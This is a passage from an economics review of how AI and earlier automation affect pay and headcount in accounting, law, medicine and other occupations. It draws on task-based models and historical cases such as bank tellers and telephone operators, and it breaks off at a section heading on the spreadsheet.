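The model's predictions are also relative to the rest of the economy. Autor and Thompson's slides show total employment growing by about 49 per cent and average hourly pay by about 20 per cent between 1980 and 2018. An occupation whose employment grew by 20 per cent over those years would count as shrinking by about a fifth relative to total employment. If software takes over accountants' inexpert work, the number of accountants could therefore still rise without contradicting the model.

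Another simplification is to rank expertise on a single scale, so that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) compares what employers pay for schooling and for experience before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the occupations most exposed to AI, the extra pay for schooling fell, while the extra pay for experience rose early in careers and fell later. The paper's explanation is that the tool supplies knowledge that people can write down, which makes knowledge gained through practice scarcer. If so, the same tool can lower the pay for one kind of expertise and raise it for another within a single job.

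Autor and Thompson describe their evidence as "illustrative rather than definitive". The link between expertise and pay seems better supported than the link between expertise and headcount. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, Klein Teeselink and Carey separately analysed job postings in 39 countries and found that, after ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise a job needed, but not where automation lowered it.

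### One task in accounting, law and medicine

Applying the model to AI requires knowing whether the tasks it takes over are the harder or the easier parts of a job. Anthropic's *Economic Research* examined this by supposing that the tasks people bring to Claude disappeared from their jobs. On average, the remaining work would need less skill, because people use Claude for tasks that need more education than most. Travel agents, for example, would no longer plan complex trips but would still sell tickets. The effect would be the opposite for property managers, who would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiating contracts.

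In accounting, reconciliation means finding out why two sets of records disagree. For a qualified accountant, it is an inexpert task. If AI does it, accountants will spend more of their time on judgements about tax and reporting, so their pay should rise and their numbers should grow more slowly than those of other workers. For accounting clerks, difficult reconciliation is part of the expert work that earlier software left them. Losing it should make their job easier to enter and worse paid, reversing the trend of the past four decades. The number of clerks would rise only if employers still needed people for the remaining simple tasks. If software does those too, the number will probably fall, as it did for telephone operators, rather than rise, as it did for inventory clerks.

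Automating the first draft of a standard contract could affect experienced and new lawyers differently. Experienced lawyers find this task easier than negotiating terms or advising on a dispute, so losing it should make the rest of their work more valuable. For a first-year lawyer, the draft may be the most skilled work a client will pay for. The census counts both in one occupation, so the average for that occupation would hide the difference. Autor and Thompson likewise expect AI to raise the pay of senior software engineers, who lose routine coding, and to lower that of juniors, whose main skill was writing working code.

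AI drafting can also help people outside the profession do its work. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, extend the model to tools that make a task easier without taking it over. A paralegal with AI guidance could then produce documents that used to need a lawyer. This widens the pool of people able to do the work, though they may not be allowed to sell it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that licensing as well as skill determines who can enter an occupation. Where a licence is required, AI increases the number of people who can enter only indirectly, for example by making the licence cheaper to obtain.

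Diagnosing patients from symptoms and test results is among the most expert things doctors do, and Autor and Thompson expect that doctors' pay may fall if AI does it well. They expect nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rather than a rush of new doctors, to take on diagnosis and earn more for it, if the law allows it. More people would then diagnose patients, though the number of doctors need not rise.

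Hosseini and Lichtinger's results suggest the opposite for the most highly trained occupations. They had language models rate 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations for the expertise each task needs, with and without AI, and for how much time AI would save. The time savings grew with the expertise of the occupation. The number of people newly able to enter an occupation also grew, but dropped sharply near the top, because few workers there have enough expertise to qualify even after AI lowers the requirements. Pay at the top therefore rises in their simulated economy. The ratings are hard to check, as they acknowledge, and the calculation leaves out how quickly employers adopt the tools.

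In a second version of the model, workers can retrain at a cost that depends on both their old job and their new one, so a nurse can move into medicine far more easily than into law. When retraining costs fall, newcomers enter well-paid intellectual work and push its pay down, with about 80 per cent of the effect arriving within nine years. Whether AI raises or lowers doctors' pay therefore depends partly on how many people are already nearly able to do a doctor's work, and on whether licensing rules let them do it.

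## What the remaining tasks become worth

In the expertise model, a worker's pay depends on how many other people could do the tasks that machines leave. Pay also depends on how much those tasks matter to the finished service, and their importance can change even if nobody new enters the occupation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10 per cent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that last tenth becomes a better job and when it becomes a smaller one that fewer people do.

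### Four tasks that multiply

The value of the remaining tasks depends largely on how the tasks in a job combine. If their values add up, automating one doesn't change the value of the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead applies Kremer's O-ring idea, in which the qualities of the steps multiply, to the tasks of a single worker. Under this assumption, a clever legal argument is worth little if the lawyer has misread the contract.

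Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model in a simple form. A worker has h hours and divides them among n tasks. The quality of a task done by hand is a × the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's skill. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ, for a rent r. If the machine takes over k tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the n − k that remain, and output becomes

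Q = θ^k × (ah / (n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a job has four tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Working alone, the worker spends a quarter of the day on each task and reaches a quality of 0.25. The machine's quality is also 0.25.

| Tasks the machine does | Share of the day for each remaining task | Output | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
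| 0 | 1/4 | 0.25^4 = 0.0039 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.25 × (1/3)^3 = 0.0093 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.25^2 × (1/2)^2 = 0.0156 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25^3 × 1 = 0.0156 | 4 |
| 4 | none | 0.25^4 = 0.0039 | 1 |

The machine only matches the worker's old standard, so all of the gain comes from the worker's extra time on the other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Automating the third task adds nothing because two effects cancel out. The worker was spending half the day on that task and doing it twice as well as the machine would, so handing it over halves its quality, but the freed time doubles the quality of the last task. Automating the fourth task lowers output, because the worker was spending the whole day on it and doing it four times as well as the machine would.

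The focus mechanism can make even a poor machine worth using. With four tasks, automating the first raises output as long as the machine's quality, θ, is above about 0.105, which is less than half the worker's own standard. Each further task requires a better machine, because the worker has more time for it. To take over the last task without lowering output, the machine needs a quality of 1, the standard a worker reaches by spending all day on that task.

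The size of these gains should not be taken literally. In a job with 20 equal tasks, automating one frees a twentieth of the day, and the formula makes output 2.65 times as large because 19 small improvements multiply together. No client would pay that much more because the provider had 5 per cent more time for each remaining task. The model also assumes that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. If quality rose only with the square root of time, and the machine again matched the worker's starting standard, output in the four-task example would be about 1.5, 2 and 2 times its starting level after one, two and three tasks were automated, and automating the fourth would still reduce it.

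### Pay, adoption and exposure scores

If the worker in the example left before any automation, the firm would lose its entire output of 1. If the worker left after three tasks had been automated, output would fall from 4 to 1, a loss of 3. The worker's contribution has therefore tripled, which is why Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation. Whether it does depends on the worker's bargaining position and on how many others could do the last task.

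The model also implies that firms will often adopt machines in bundles. Suppose the starting output is worth $1,000 a week and each task's machine rents for $1,400 a week. Automating one task adds $1,370 to weekly output, so the firm would lose $30. Automating two adds $3,000 for a rent of $2,800, so the firm gains $200. A firm that tried the machines one at a time would reject both, and a small cut in rent or rise in quality could lead firms to adopt both at once. This helps explain why a profession may change little for years after a capable tool appears.

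Feigenbaum and Gross studied how the same kind of interdependence slowed the adoption of mechanical call switching at AT&T, the American telephone company, where operators once made up more than half of the workforce. The technology dated from the 1880s, but AT&T began to introduce it only in the late 1910s and took nearly a century to automate this one function. Almost every other part of the business had grown up around the manual switchboard, so the firm had to change along with the equipment.

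Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. In their model, automating two tasks in the four-task job quadruples output per worker. The job's average exposure score would be 50 per cent, which a reader might take to mean that half the job has disappeared.

The conclusion is safe for pay but less so for headcount, which depends on what happens to the extra output. If lawyers use the freed hours to think harder about the same cases, clients get a better service and the firm needs as many lawyers as before. If clients instead get the same service at a lower price, the demand formula applies with A at 4. An elasticity of 1.5 would then double the number of workers, while 0.5 would halve it, as the naive reading of the score suggests. At the estimate of 0.44 for American health care, the number would fall by slightly more,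 54 per cent. The focus mechanism therefore magnifies the effect of demand on headcount, whether that effect is a rise or a fall.

### Chains of steps

The order of tasks makes no difference in the O-ring model, but it matters in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* because someone has to check what AI produces, and the number of checks depends on which steps are next to each other. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI can fetch, analyse and draft, passing its output from one step to the next, and the data scientist checks only the draft. The paper calls such a run of steps a chain, in which the unchecked steps count as automated and the checked one as augmented.

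A chain of AI steps takes the same time to check however long it is, but a longer chain is more likely to contain an error. Suppose an accountant's monthly report has three steps. By hand, pulling the figures takes 20 minutes, classifying the unusual items takes 8 and writing the report takes 60. Checking any AI output takes 15 minutes, and if the output is wrong the accountant runs the AI again and checks again. If AI gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, checking a single step takes an average of 15 / 0.9, or about 17 minutes, including repeat checks.

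Handing classification to AI saves time when AI also does the steps before and after it, even though the accountant, who needs only 8 minutes, would be faster at classification on its own. If the accountant keeps that step, AI's work has to be checked twice, once after it pulls the figures (about 17 minutes) and again after it writes the report (about 17 minutes), which brings the total to about 41 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the accountant checks only the finished report, the expected time is 15 / 0.9^3, or about 21 minutes.

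The example also shows how a small improvement in AI can reorganise a job. If AI gets each step right 65 per cent of the time, the accountant finishes quickest, in about 51 minutes, by doing the first two steps by hand and using AI only to write the report. At 70 per cent, it is quickest to let AI do all three steps, which takes about 44 minutes. That five-point improvement changes the accountant's work from preparing the report to checking it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* offers this as an explanation for why better AI can produce little gain for a time and then a sudden one.

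A job whose AI-suitable steps are consecutive will therefore change more than a job with the same number of them scattered among other tasks. An earlier version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand AI the research, slides and examples as one block of preparation, whereas a tutor does similar things in the middle of a conversation with a student. Much professional work resembles one or the other. Preparing a routine tax return is more like lecturing, and consulting with a patient is more like tutoring.

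To test the model, the paper's five economists needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people used it for, and the order of the steps. For the first two, they linked O*NET's task lists to human ratings of the tasks' exposure to AI and to Anthropic's usage records. O*NET does not list tasks in order, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in sequence. They also used a catalogue of business processes that practitioners had listed in order.

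In both datasets, steps done by AI came in consecutive runs far more often than expected by chance. People were more likely to use AI for similar steps in workflows where they also used it for the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of steps exposed to AI, AI did less of the work when those steps were more spread out.

These are correlations, and adjacent steps may resemble each other in ways the exposure ratings miss. Comparing similar steps across workflows partly addresses this. The machine-made ordering is less of a concern, because the same method largely reproduced the sequences in the business catalogue and in logs of real work.

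It is harder to assume, for the professions, that one check at the end takes the same effort however much AI has done beforehand and catches whatever went wrong. A reader can judge whether a report makes sense without noticing that a figure in it came from the wrong ledger. If an accountant has to trace each figure back to its source, checking time grows with the chain of AI steps and much of the saving disappears. In many professional services, a law, payment rule or liability rule also requires a licensed person to approve the work. Requiring approval of the final document does little to stop a long chain, which needs a check there anyway, but requiring approval at each stage would break the chain up.

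### How firms redraw jobs

Over a longer period, firms can change which tasks belong to which job, rather than leaving workers with the same job and less of it to do. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models a labour market in which each job pays the rate for its most expert task. Adding easy tasks to a job means paying the expert rate for them, but dividing the work means each new person has to reconstruct what the last one did. Firms draw the boundary where these two costs balance, and AI can shift it by changing either of them. A tool can do this without automating any task, simply by making it easier to pick up someone else's file.

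When AI automates a task inside a job, the effect on the job depends on what it takes to run the tool. If the tool has standard inputs and outputs that anyone can handle, the job tends to split. If running it well requires context the worker already has, Gans finds that a mid-level job can become wider. He also finds that the forces that hold a job together can preserve a senior job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task.

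Invented figures show one way this could happen in a law firm. A partner costs $300 an hour and a junior $80. The junior drafts an agreement in six hours, and the partner spends an hour explaining what the client wants and another correcting the draft, so the work costs $1,080. With AI, the partner no longer has to brief a junior and spends two and a half hours writing the instructions and correcting the result, which costs $750 plus the cost of the software. The partner now spends a quarter more time on each agreement, and the junior spends none.

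In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI begins to read images. The hospital could combine the radiologist's remaining work, advising other doctors, with the job of overseeing the AI, which would reward people with broad skills. Or it could leave the advice to a senior clinician and hire a specialist for the oversight, which would reward people who are best at one thing. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* likewise makes no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Once AI takes over the skilled steps, a broad job needs fewer skills and costs less to fill, but handing work between two narrow jobs also becomes easier.

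Evidence on how jobs are being reorganised is still thin, and the best of it comes from freelance work, where clients can quickly change what they ask for. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) examines postings on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. In the average AI-related posting, 8.4 per cent of task pairs were ones that clients had seldom requested together before generative AI, compared with 2.4 per cent in other postings. Nearly all of these pairs combined two tasks that were each already common. For example, some clients wanted AI-generated video along with editing and motion graphics.

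Chin and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for the type of work and the month, budgets for fixed-price AI-related projects were about 52 per cent higher than for other projects, and freelancers on hourly AI-related contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. Clients offered hourly rates only about 1.5 per cent higher. In this market, the remaining work seems to have grown much more in quantity than in price. This doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since clients who ask for AI skills may simply have larger projects. Freelance video work is also very different from work in a licensed profession.

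### A bottleneck in scientific research

The O-ring model predicts that the tasks machines leave to people become bottleneck tasks, which limit the whole service. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, made one of the few direct measurements by surveying 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research.

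AI had made hypotheses easier to produce, but experiments had not kept up. About 41 per cent of the scientists reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, against about 25 per cent who reported a smaller one. Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as running physical experiments and collecting data.

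Checking has itself become a bottleneck. Codreanu told Hall that 89 per cent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. Checking is harder in some fields than in others. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a predicted protein function, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

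The survey recruited scientists from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI, and relied on their own estimates of the time they saved. Most of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI. The direction of the result is still plausible, since a company with an interest in fast science has little reason to exaggerate the delays.

The survey leaves the effect on pay open. It measured a queue for experiments, which raises the value of whatever is scarce in the laboratory. If skilled experimenters are scarce, the O-ring account of pay holds. If the shortage is instead of equipment, materials or time for cells to grow, the scientist's extra seven hours do little to shorten the queue. Professional work has similar limits, such as the number of operating theatres or a court's calendar, so a lawyer who prepares a case in half the time still waits for the same hearing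 date.

### When the remaining tasks lose their value

The argument fails where clients can separate one task from the rest. Garicano, Li and Wu, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, distinguish strong bundles, whose tasks are worth more when one person does them together, from weak bundles, where AI can take over a task and leave a narrower job. Content writing on Upwork looks like a weak bundle. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for it fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, apparently because clients could ask ChatGPT for a blog post directly. In the same data, postings for video and animation, for which people use ChatGPT less often, grew by about a third relative to the marketplace between early 2023 and late 2025. But 20 of the 63 categories of work did not fit this pattern, either gaining share despite heavy use of ChatGPT or losing share despite light use.

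In accounting, payroll is a plausible example of a task whose automation doesn't make the remaining work more valuable. A small business can buy payroll software and keep the same accountant for its tax return, but the accountant won't prepare a better return just because the software runs the payroll. If the return was already good enough, the accountant has no use for the freed hours, and the job shrinks by the time payroll used to take.

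Jobs with few tasks are also at risk, for reasons of cost. Imas supposes that automating a task requires an investment of $10 million. If 19 other tasks remain, the firm still has to employ the worker, but if this is the last one, the firm saves the entire wage and so has much more reason to invest. Imas applies this to truck drivers, whose work centres on driving, and contrasts them with management consultants, who combine at least seven or eight distinct tasks. Medical transcriptionists, a support occupation in medicine, are closer to truck drivers because their main task is turning a doctor's speech into text.

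The other failure occurs when a machine becomes good enough at the last task. In the four-task example, the machine does three tasks and the worker spends the whole day on the fourth. The worker's contribution is the output the firm would lose by automating that task too. The starting output is again 1, and the rent is left out.

| Machine quality, θ | Output with the worker on the last task | Output with no worker | Worker's contribution |
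|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 187 | 168 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 248 | 246 | 2 |
| 1.00 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The worker's contribution rises ninefold as the machine improves from 0.25 to 0.75, and then falls to zero. Until the fall begins, a professional whose pay is rising would have good reason to think that AI complements the work, and could not foresee the fall from past pay. Gans adds that the effect on wages becomes hard to predict once full automation is a credible option, because the firm can use that option in bargaining even while it still needs the worker. Once the worker's contribution falls below the wage, the firm is better off without the worker.

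A sign-off requirement can keep a professional employed past that point, because the firm cannot sell the work without an approved signature. Pay then depends less on what the professional adds to the quality of the work than on how many licence holders compete to sign it.

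## What earlier technologies did to occupations

In the models, a tool can enlarge or shrink an occupation, depending on how clients respond and which tasks remain. Earlier technologies did both. *Technology and jobs* (2022) systematically reviewed 127 studies. Of those that estimated a net effect on employment, the largest group, 35 per cent, found that the effect depended on the kind of technology or the part of the workforce studied. Only 16 of the 127 studies reported on all three of displacement, new work and the extra spending from higher incomes.

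### Computers and occupations since 1980

Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, followed 317 American occupations through the censuses of 1980, 1990 and 2000 and a similar survey in 2013. He used the share of an occupation's workers who said they used a computer at work as a proxy for automation. He reasoned that when a computer takes over a task, someone still has to start it, supervise it and use the result, so workers in automated occupations should be computer users. The measure is rough, because its correlation with experts' ratings of how automated each occupation was is 0.45 and a single survey from 2001 is used for all the years from 2000 to 2013.

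In the average occupation, 42 per cent of workers used a computer. Bessen estimates that employment in occupations with that level of use grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than in occupations with no computer use. This is a large difference, since the average occupation grew by 1.2 per cent a year. Adjusting for how easily employers could move the work abroad raised the estimate to 1.7 points.

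An occupation may grow by taking work from others, however, so Bessen also split the data into 243 industries and added the average computer use of everyone in the same industry. Occupations grew more slowly the more other people in their industry used computers. Taking both effects together, average computer use was associated with a net employment gain of about 0.45 per cent a year, which would add up to 16 per cent over the 33 years. Without the adjustment for offshoring, the net effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This is good evidence against large overall job losses from computers, but weak evidence for overall gains. The effects also differed by pay. In the best-paid quarter of occupations, 70 per cent of workers used computers, and employment rose with computer use. In the worst-paid quarter, 17 per cent used them, and the net effect was a loss of 0.43 per cent a year.

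An occupation can gain from its tools even when its industry needs less labour. Let σ, the elasticity of substitution, measure how readily firms shift work towards an occupation when its services become cheaper than those of other occupations, and let S be the occupation's share of the industry's wage bill. In the standard model, of which Bessen uses a variant, a 1 per cent productivity gain changes the occupation's own headcount by

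(σ − 1) + S(ε − σ) per cent

and the headcount of every other occupation in the industry by S(ε − σ) per cent. If one occupation does all the work, S is 1 and the first expression becomes ε − 1, as in the demand formula. Now suppose that designers earn a fifth of a publisher's wage bill, that σ is 3 and that ε is only 0.5. Software that makes designers 10 per cent more productive raises their number by about 15 per cent and cuts everyone else's by about 5 per cent. The publisher's total wage bill falls by about 1 per cent. A growing profession can likewise leave its support occupations with fewer jobs than it has gained.

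Bessen describes his analysis as "not strictly causal". He found that computer use in one decade predicted employment growth in the next, while growth did not predict later computer use. Employers therefore probably did not buy computers simply because an occupation was growing. A third factor could still explain both. The occupations that used computers most were well paid and had a high share of graduates, and demand for their services might have grown anyway as the country became richer. Bessen cites two studies with stronger designs, one of a British tax incentive for small firms and one of the spread of broadband in Norway. Both found a similar pattern, in which technology increased analytical work and reduced routine office work.

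He also checked which of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census still existed in 2010. Many had disappeared. Some, such as boardinghouse keepers, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, and others, such as telegraph operators, because a new product made them obsolete. He attributed only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. He looked only for complete disappearance, so an occupation that lost nine-tenths of its workers would still count as a survivor.

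### Bank tellers before and after the smartphone

The bank teller is a well-known example of an occupation that survived automation. The number of automated teller machines (ATMs) in the United States grew from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, according to the economics blog econlife (2015). The machines took over two of a teller's most common tasks, dispensing cash and taking deposits. Teller jobs survived because banks opened more branches, according to Bessen (2015) in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004, which made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The remaining tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them financial products.

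By Bessen's two figures, the number of urban tellers fell by about 7 per cent (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93). Banks would have had to increase their branches by 54 per cent, rather than 43 per cent, to keep the number level. Deregulation, which had nothing to do with ATMs, also did much to preserve teller jobs, because states, and then Congress in 1994, removed limits on where banks could open branches. If deregulation accounted for half of the new branches, ATMs on their own would have cut the number of urban tellers by about a fifth.

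Accounts of bank teller employment after the ATM's introduction differ on whether the number of tellers doubled, held steady or grew quickly, mainly because they cover different years and measure different things. A University of Michigan page about the ATM has the longest series.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Teller jobs | 1970 to 2010 | From just under 300,000 to about 600,000 |
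| econlife | Tellers | 1985 to 2002 | From 500,000 to 527,000 |
| Bessen | Tellers per urban branch, and urban branches | 1988 to 2004 | Together imply a fall of about 7 per cent |
| Bessen | Full-time equivalents (total hours divided by 2,080) | From 2000 | Up 2 per cent a year |

Together, the first two series suggest that most of the long rise came before 1985, when ATMs were still fairly rare. Bank employment rose sharply in the 1970s and early 1980s, partly because of deregulation, then fell during the savings and loan crisis, when many small lenders failed. According to Bessen, the decline lasted through the 1990s, so a series that begins in 2000 starts near a low point. The count of full-time equivalents also rises when part-time tellers work longer hours, even if banks hire nobody. When ATMs were spreading fastest, the number of tellers was roughly flat while total American employment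 grew by about a quarter.

Teller employment fell later, from about 560,000 in 2010 to about 364,000 in 2022, a drop of 35 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, argues that phones reduced teller jobs when ATMs had not because phones changed how banks deliver their services. ATMs took over some of a teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch, where people had to do everything the machine could not. A banking app lets customers pay bills, move money and deposit cheques without visiting a branch, so fewer of them needed the tasks that tellers still did. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) adds that the Check 21 Act of 2003 made it easier to deposit cheques by phone, because it let banks process images of cheques instead of the paper.

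Oks's post responds to a popular use of this history. It opens with an interview in which US Vice President J. D. Vance said that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. In a closing passage that the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes, Oks calls the ATM parable "a comforting narrative" and "only the first half of the story".

The argument points to a gap in the O-ring model, because the last task gains value only while customers still want a form of the service that includes it. But it is easier to tell in hindsight whether a technology automated tasks or replaced the way a service works. An app also automates tasks, and in 1990 an ATM in a supermarket might have looked like a new way of banking. The timing also doesn't show how much of the decline phones caused, because banks were merging and closing branches after the financial crisis of 2008. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard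 Chief Economist*, applies the same two stages to AI and judges it still closer to the ATM stage than to the mobile banking stage.

### Telephone operators

Telephone operators, unlike bank tellers, lost their jobs abruptly and to a single machine, on a date that local newspapers reported. In 1920 operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, made up about 2 per cent of the female workforce in the United States and 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began to replace them with rotary dials and mechanical switches, one city or exchange at a time. By 1930, 32 per cent of its telephones had dials, and by 1940, 60 per cent did, so at any moment some cities had automated and similar ones had not. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939.

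Feigenbaum and Gross (*Answering the Call of Automation*, 2024) used these differences to measure the effect in more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. They compared each city before and after its switch with cities that had not yet switched or never did. They found that the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover.

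Feigenbaum and Gross's estimate of how much automation reduced the number of telephone operators is probably too high. AT&T tended to automate growing cities, where the number of operators had been rising. Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, points out that Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for each city's population in the same year as they counted its operators. Adjusting for population growth hid much of the earlier rise, so cities that were about to switch looked more like the others than they were. With the published adjustment, Arora puts the average effect at −0.62 on a log scale, a fall of about 46 per cent. With population and women's employment fixed at their 1910 levels, the fall is about 36 per cent. The result is also less robust with the 1910 figures. The conclusion would survive an error in the comparison only 0.7 times as large as the biggest discrepancy visible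 before the switch, compared with about twice as large in the published version. Arora still concludes that automation reduced the number of operators.

Feigenbaum and Gross also traced what became of the women who held the jobs. Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because they usually changed their surnames when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had posted online to find more than 27,000 operators again ten years later. They compared each operator with working women of similar age, race and marital status from the same neighbourhood.

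Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later, about a third below the usual rate. Few found other work in the telephone industry. Those who had been 26 or older were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely than comparable women to have moved into a lower-paying occupation. This probably understates the damage. The census did not record income until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross had to use each occupation's typical pay, which misses women who kept their occupation but took a pay cut.

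Young women who entered the labour market after the switch to dial telephones fared better. They were as likely to have jobs as earlier cohorts, and more of them worked as typists, secretaries and waitresses. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross read this as employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, since dial telephones themselves raised productivity very little. Employment recovered less in manufacturing cities and during the Depression. The limited wage records for the period show no clear fall in young women's pay.

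An entrant had not yet learned an occupation, while a 30-year-old operator had skills that were almost useless outside a telephone company. Accountants, lawyers and doctors train for far longer than operators did, so if a machine took over most of their work, their experience may be closer to that of the older operators.

### Typesetters, human computers and translators

Desktop publishing software shifted work from typesetters to designers. Before the 1980s, a designer drew a page, sent it to a typesetter to be set in type, then marked corrections and sent it back. The software let designers make the changes themselves and see the result at once, so publishers needed fewer typesetters and more designers. Bessen gives no head counts, so the case does not show whether designers gained as many jobs as typesetters lost. The top tenth of American designers earn six-figure salaries, but Bessen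 reports that the median designer's wage had stagnated for 30 years. He blames the stagnation on schools that taught mainly print design and on employers reluctant to train people who might leave.

"Computer" was once an occupation. During the Second World War, the US Army employed women at the University of Pennsylvania to calculate the paths of artillery shells. One path took a person with a desk calculator about 20 hours. ENIAC, an electronic machine the Army funded to speed up the work, took about 30 seconds. Demand for calculation then grew enormously, but the growth created no work for people doing sums by hand, because the machine did the entire task. Elastic demand protects workers only if they still do part of the job. Some of the women moved to new work that the machine created, including six who became ENIAC's first programmers.

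The effect on translators is less settled. Google opened its free translation service in 2006 and greatly improved it in 2016 by rebuilding it around neural networks. Official American counts of interpreters and translators still rose from about 51,000 in 2008 to about 76,000 in 2018. But Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that translator employment grew more slowly in the parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more, and that the country had about 28,000 fewer translators by 2023 than it would otherwise have had. The official counts also combine written translation, which software can do cheaply, with interpreting in courts and hospitals, so written translation jobs could have declined even as the total rose.

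### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47 per cent dates from 2013, so it can now be compared with what followed. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged 70 occupations by hand. They considered 37 of these fully automatable with the technology of the time, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. A statistical model then extended the judgements to the other occupations. In 2016 Bessen checked the 37 and found that none had been fully automated. He concluded that either the judgements were wrong or economic and technical obstacles had prevented automation.

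Three years was a short time for such a test, since Frey and Osborne had spoken of a decade or two. More than a decade has now passed, and the United States still employs over a million accountants, whose work they gave a 0.94 probability of computerisation. Computers have taken over far fewer occupations than the forecast implied. It put 47 per cent of jobs in occupations with a probability above 0.7, which, read literally, meant that computers would eventually take over occupations containing at least a third of all jobs (0.7 × 47 per cent).

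Some of the individual scores look better. Tellers had a probability of 0.98, and their numbers have fallen by about a third, although many still have jobs. Telephone operators scored 0.97 and switchboard operators 0.96 (figures that also appear in *Automation and occupational mobility*, 2019), but machines had taken over most of that work decades earlier, so these scores mostly reflected past automation. Interpreters and translators scored only 0.38, shortly before machine translation improved sharply. Like other exposure scores, these did not account for whether customers would accept the result, how much more of it they would buy, or whether somebody would find a way to provide the service without the occupation.

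### Which examples survive to be told

The bank teller and telephone operator cases don't show what usually happens to an occupation, because people tend to pick examples after they know how they turned out. The teller story spread while teller numbers were still holding up, and ten years later it would have been a poor argument for automation. The choice of telephone operators was just as selective, because Feigenbaum and Gross needed a job that a machine replaced quickly and on a known date.

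Broad datasets reduce but do not eliminate the risk of missing occupations that technology wiped out. Bessen dropped 24 occupations that did not appear in every year so that he could follow the same group throughout. They held less than 3 per cent of workers, so they could hardly have turned his small average gain into a large loss, but any occupation that computers had wiped out would have been among them. Autor and Thompson excluded four collapsing occupations, which raises the same problem.

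Census categories can also hide the losses. The 1950 census had no separate line for human computers, so Bessen's count of vanished occupations could not include them. A broad category can survive even when a narrow job within it disappears or the people in it come to do entirely different work.

The choice of dates matters most in judging how a technology affected an occupation. Cotton weaving in 1900 and bank telling in 2010 would both have looked like occupations that machines had helped, but both later shrank. Early counts may instead overstate job losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. It follows employment in 84 American industries to 1998, separating firms that already had employees before 1977 from those that came later. Because new firms take time to appear and hire, a count of lawyers or accountants taken a few years after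 a new tool arrives would include most of the early cuts but miss the jobs in firms that did not yet exist.

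## Accounting

Machines have been taking over parts of accountants' work for almost half a century, and official statistics cover nearly all of that time. Mark Koziel, head of the AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, told its 2025 conference that people had predicted the end of the profession after the calculator and again after the spreadsheet. He expects AI to cause "a temporary blip", according to CFO Brew's *The death of accounting has been greatly exaggerated* (2025). The number of accountants did grow after the spreadsheet arrived, but it is much harder to establish how much of that growth the spreadsheet caused. Since the mid-2010s, official counts of accountants have moved in opposite directions.

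### The spreadsheet

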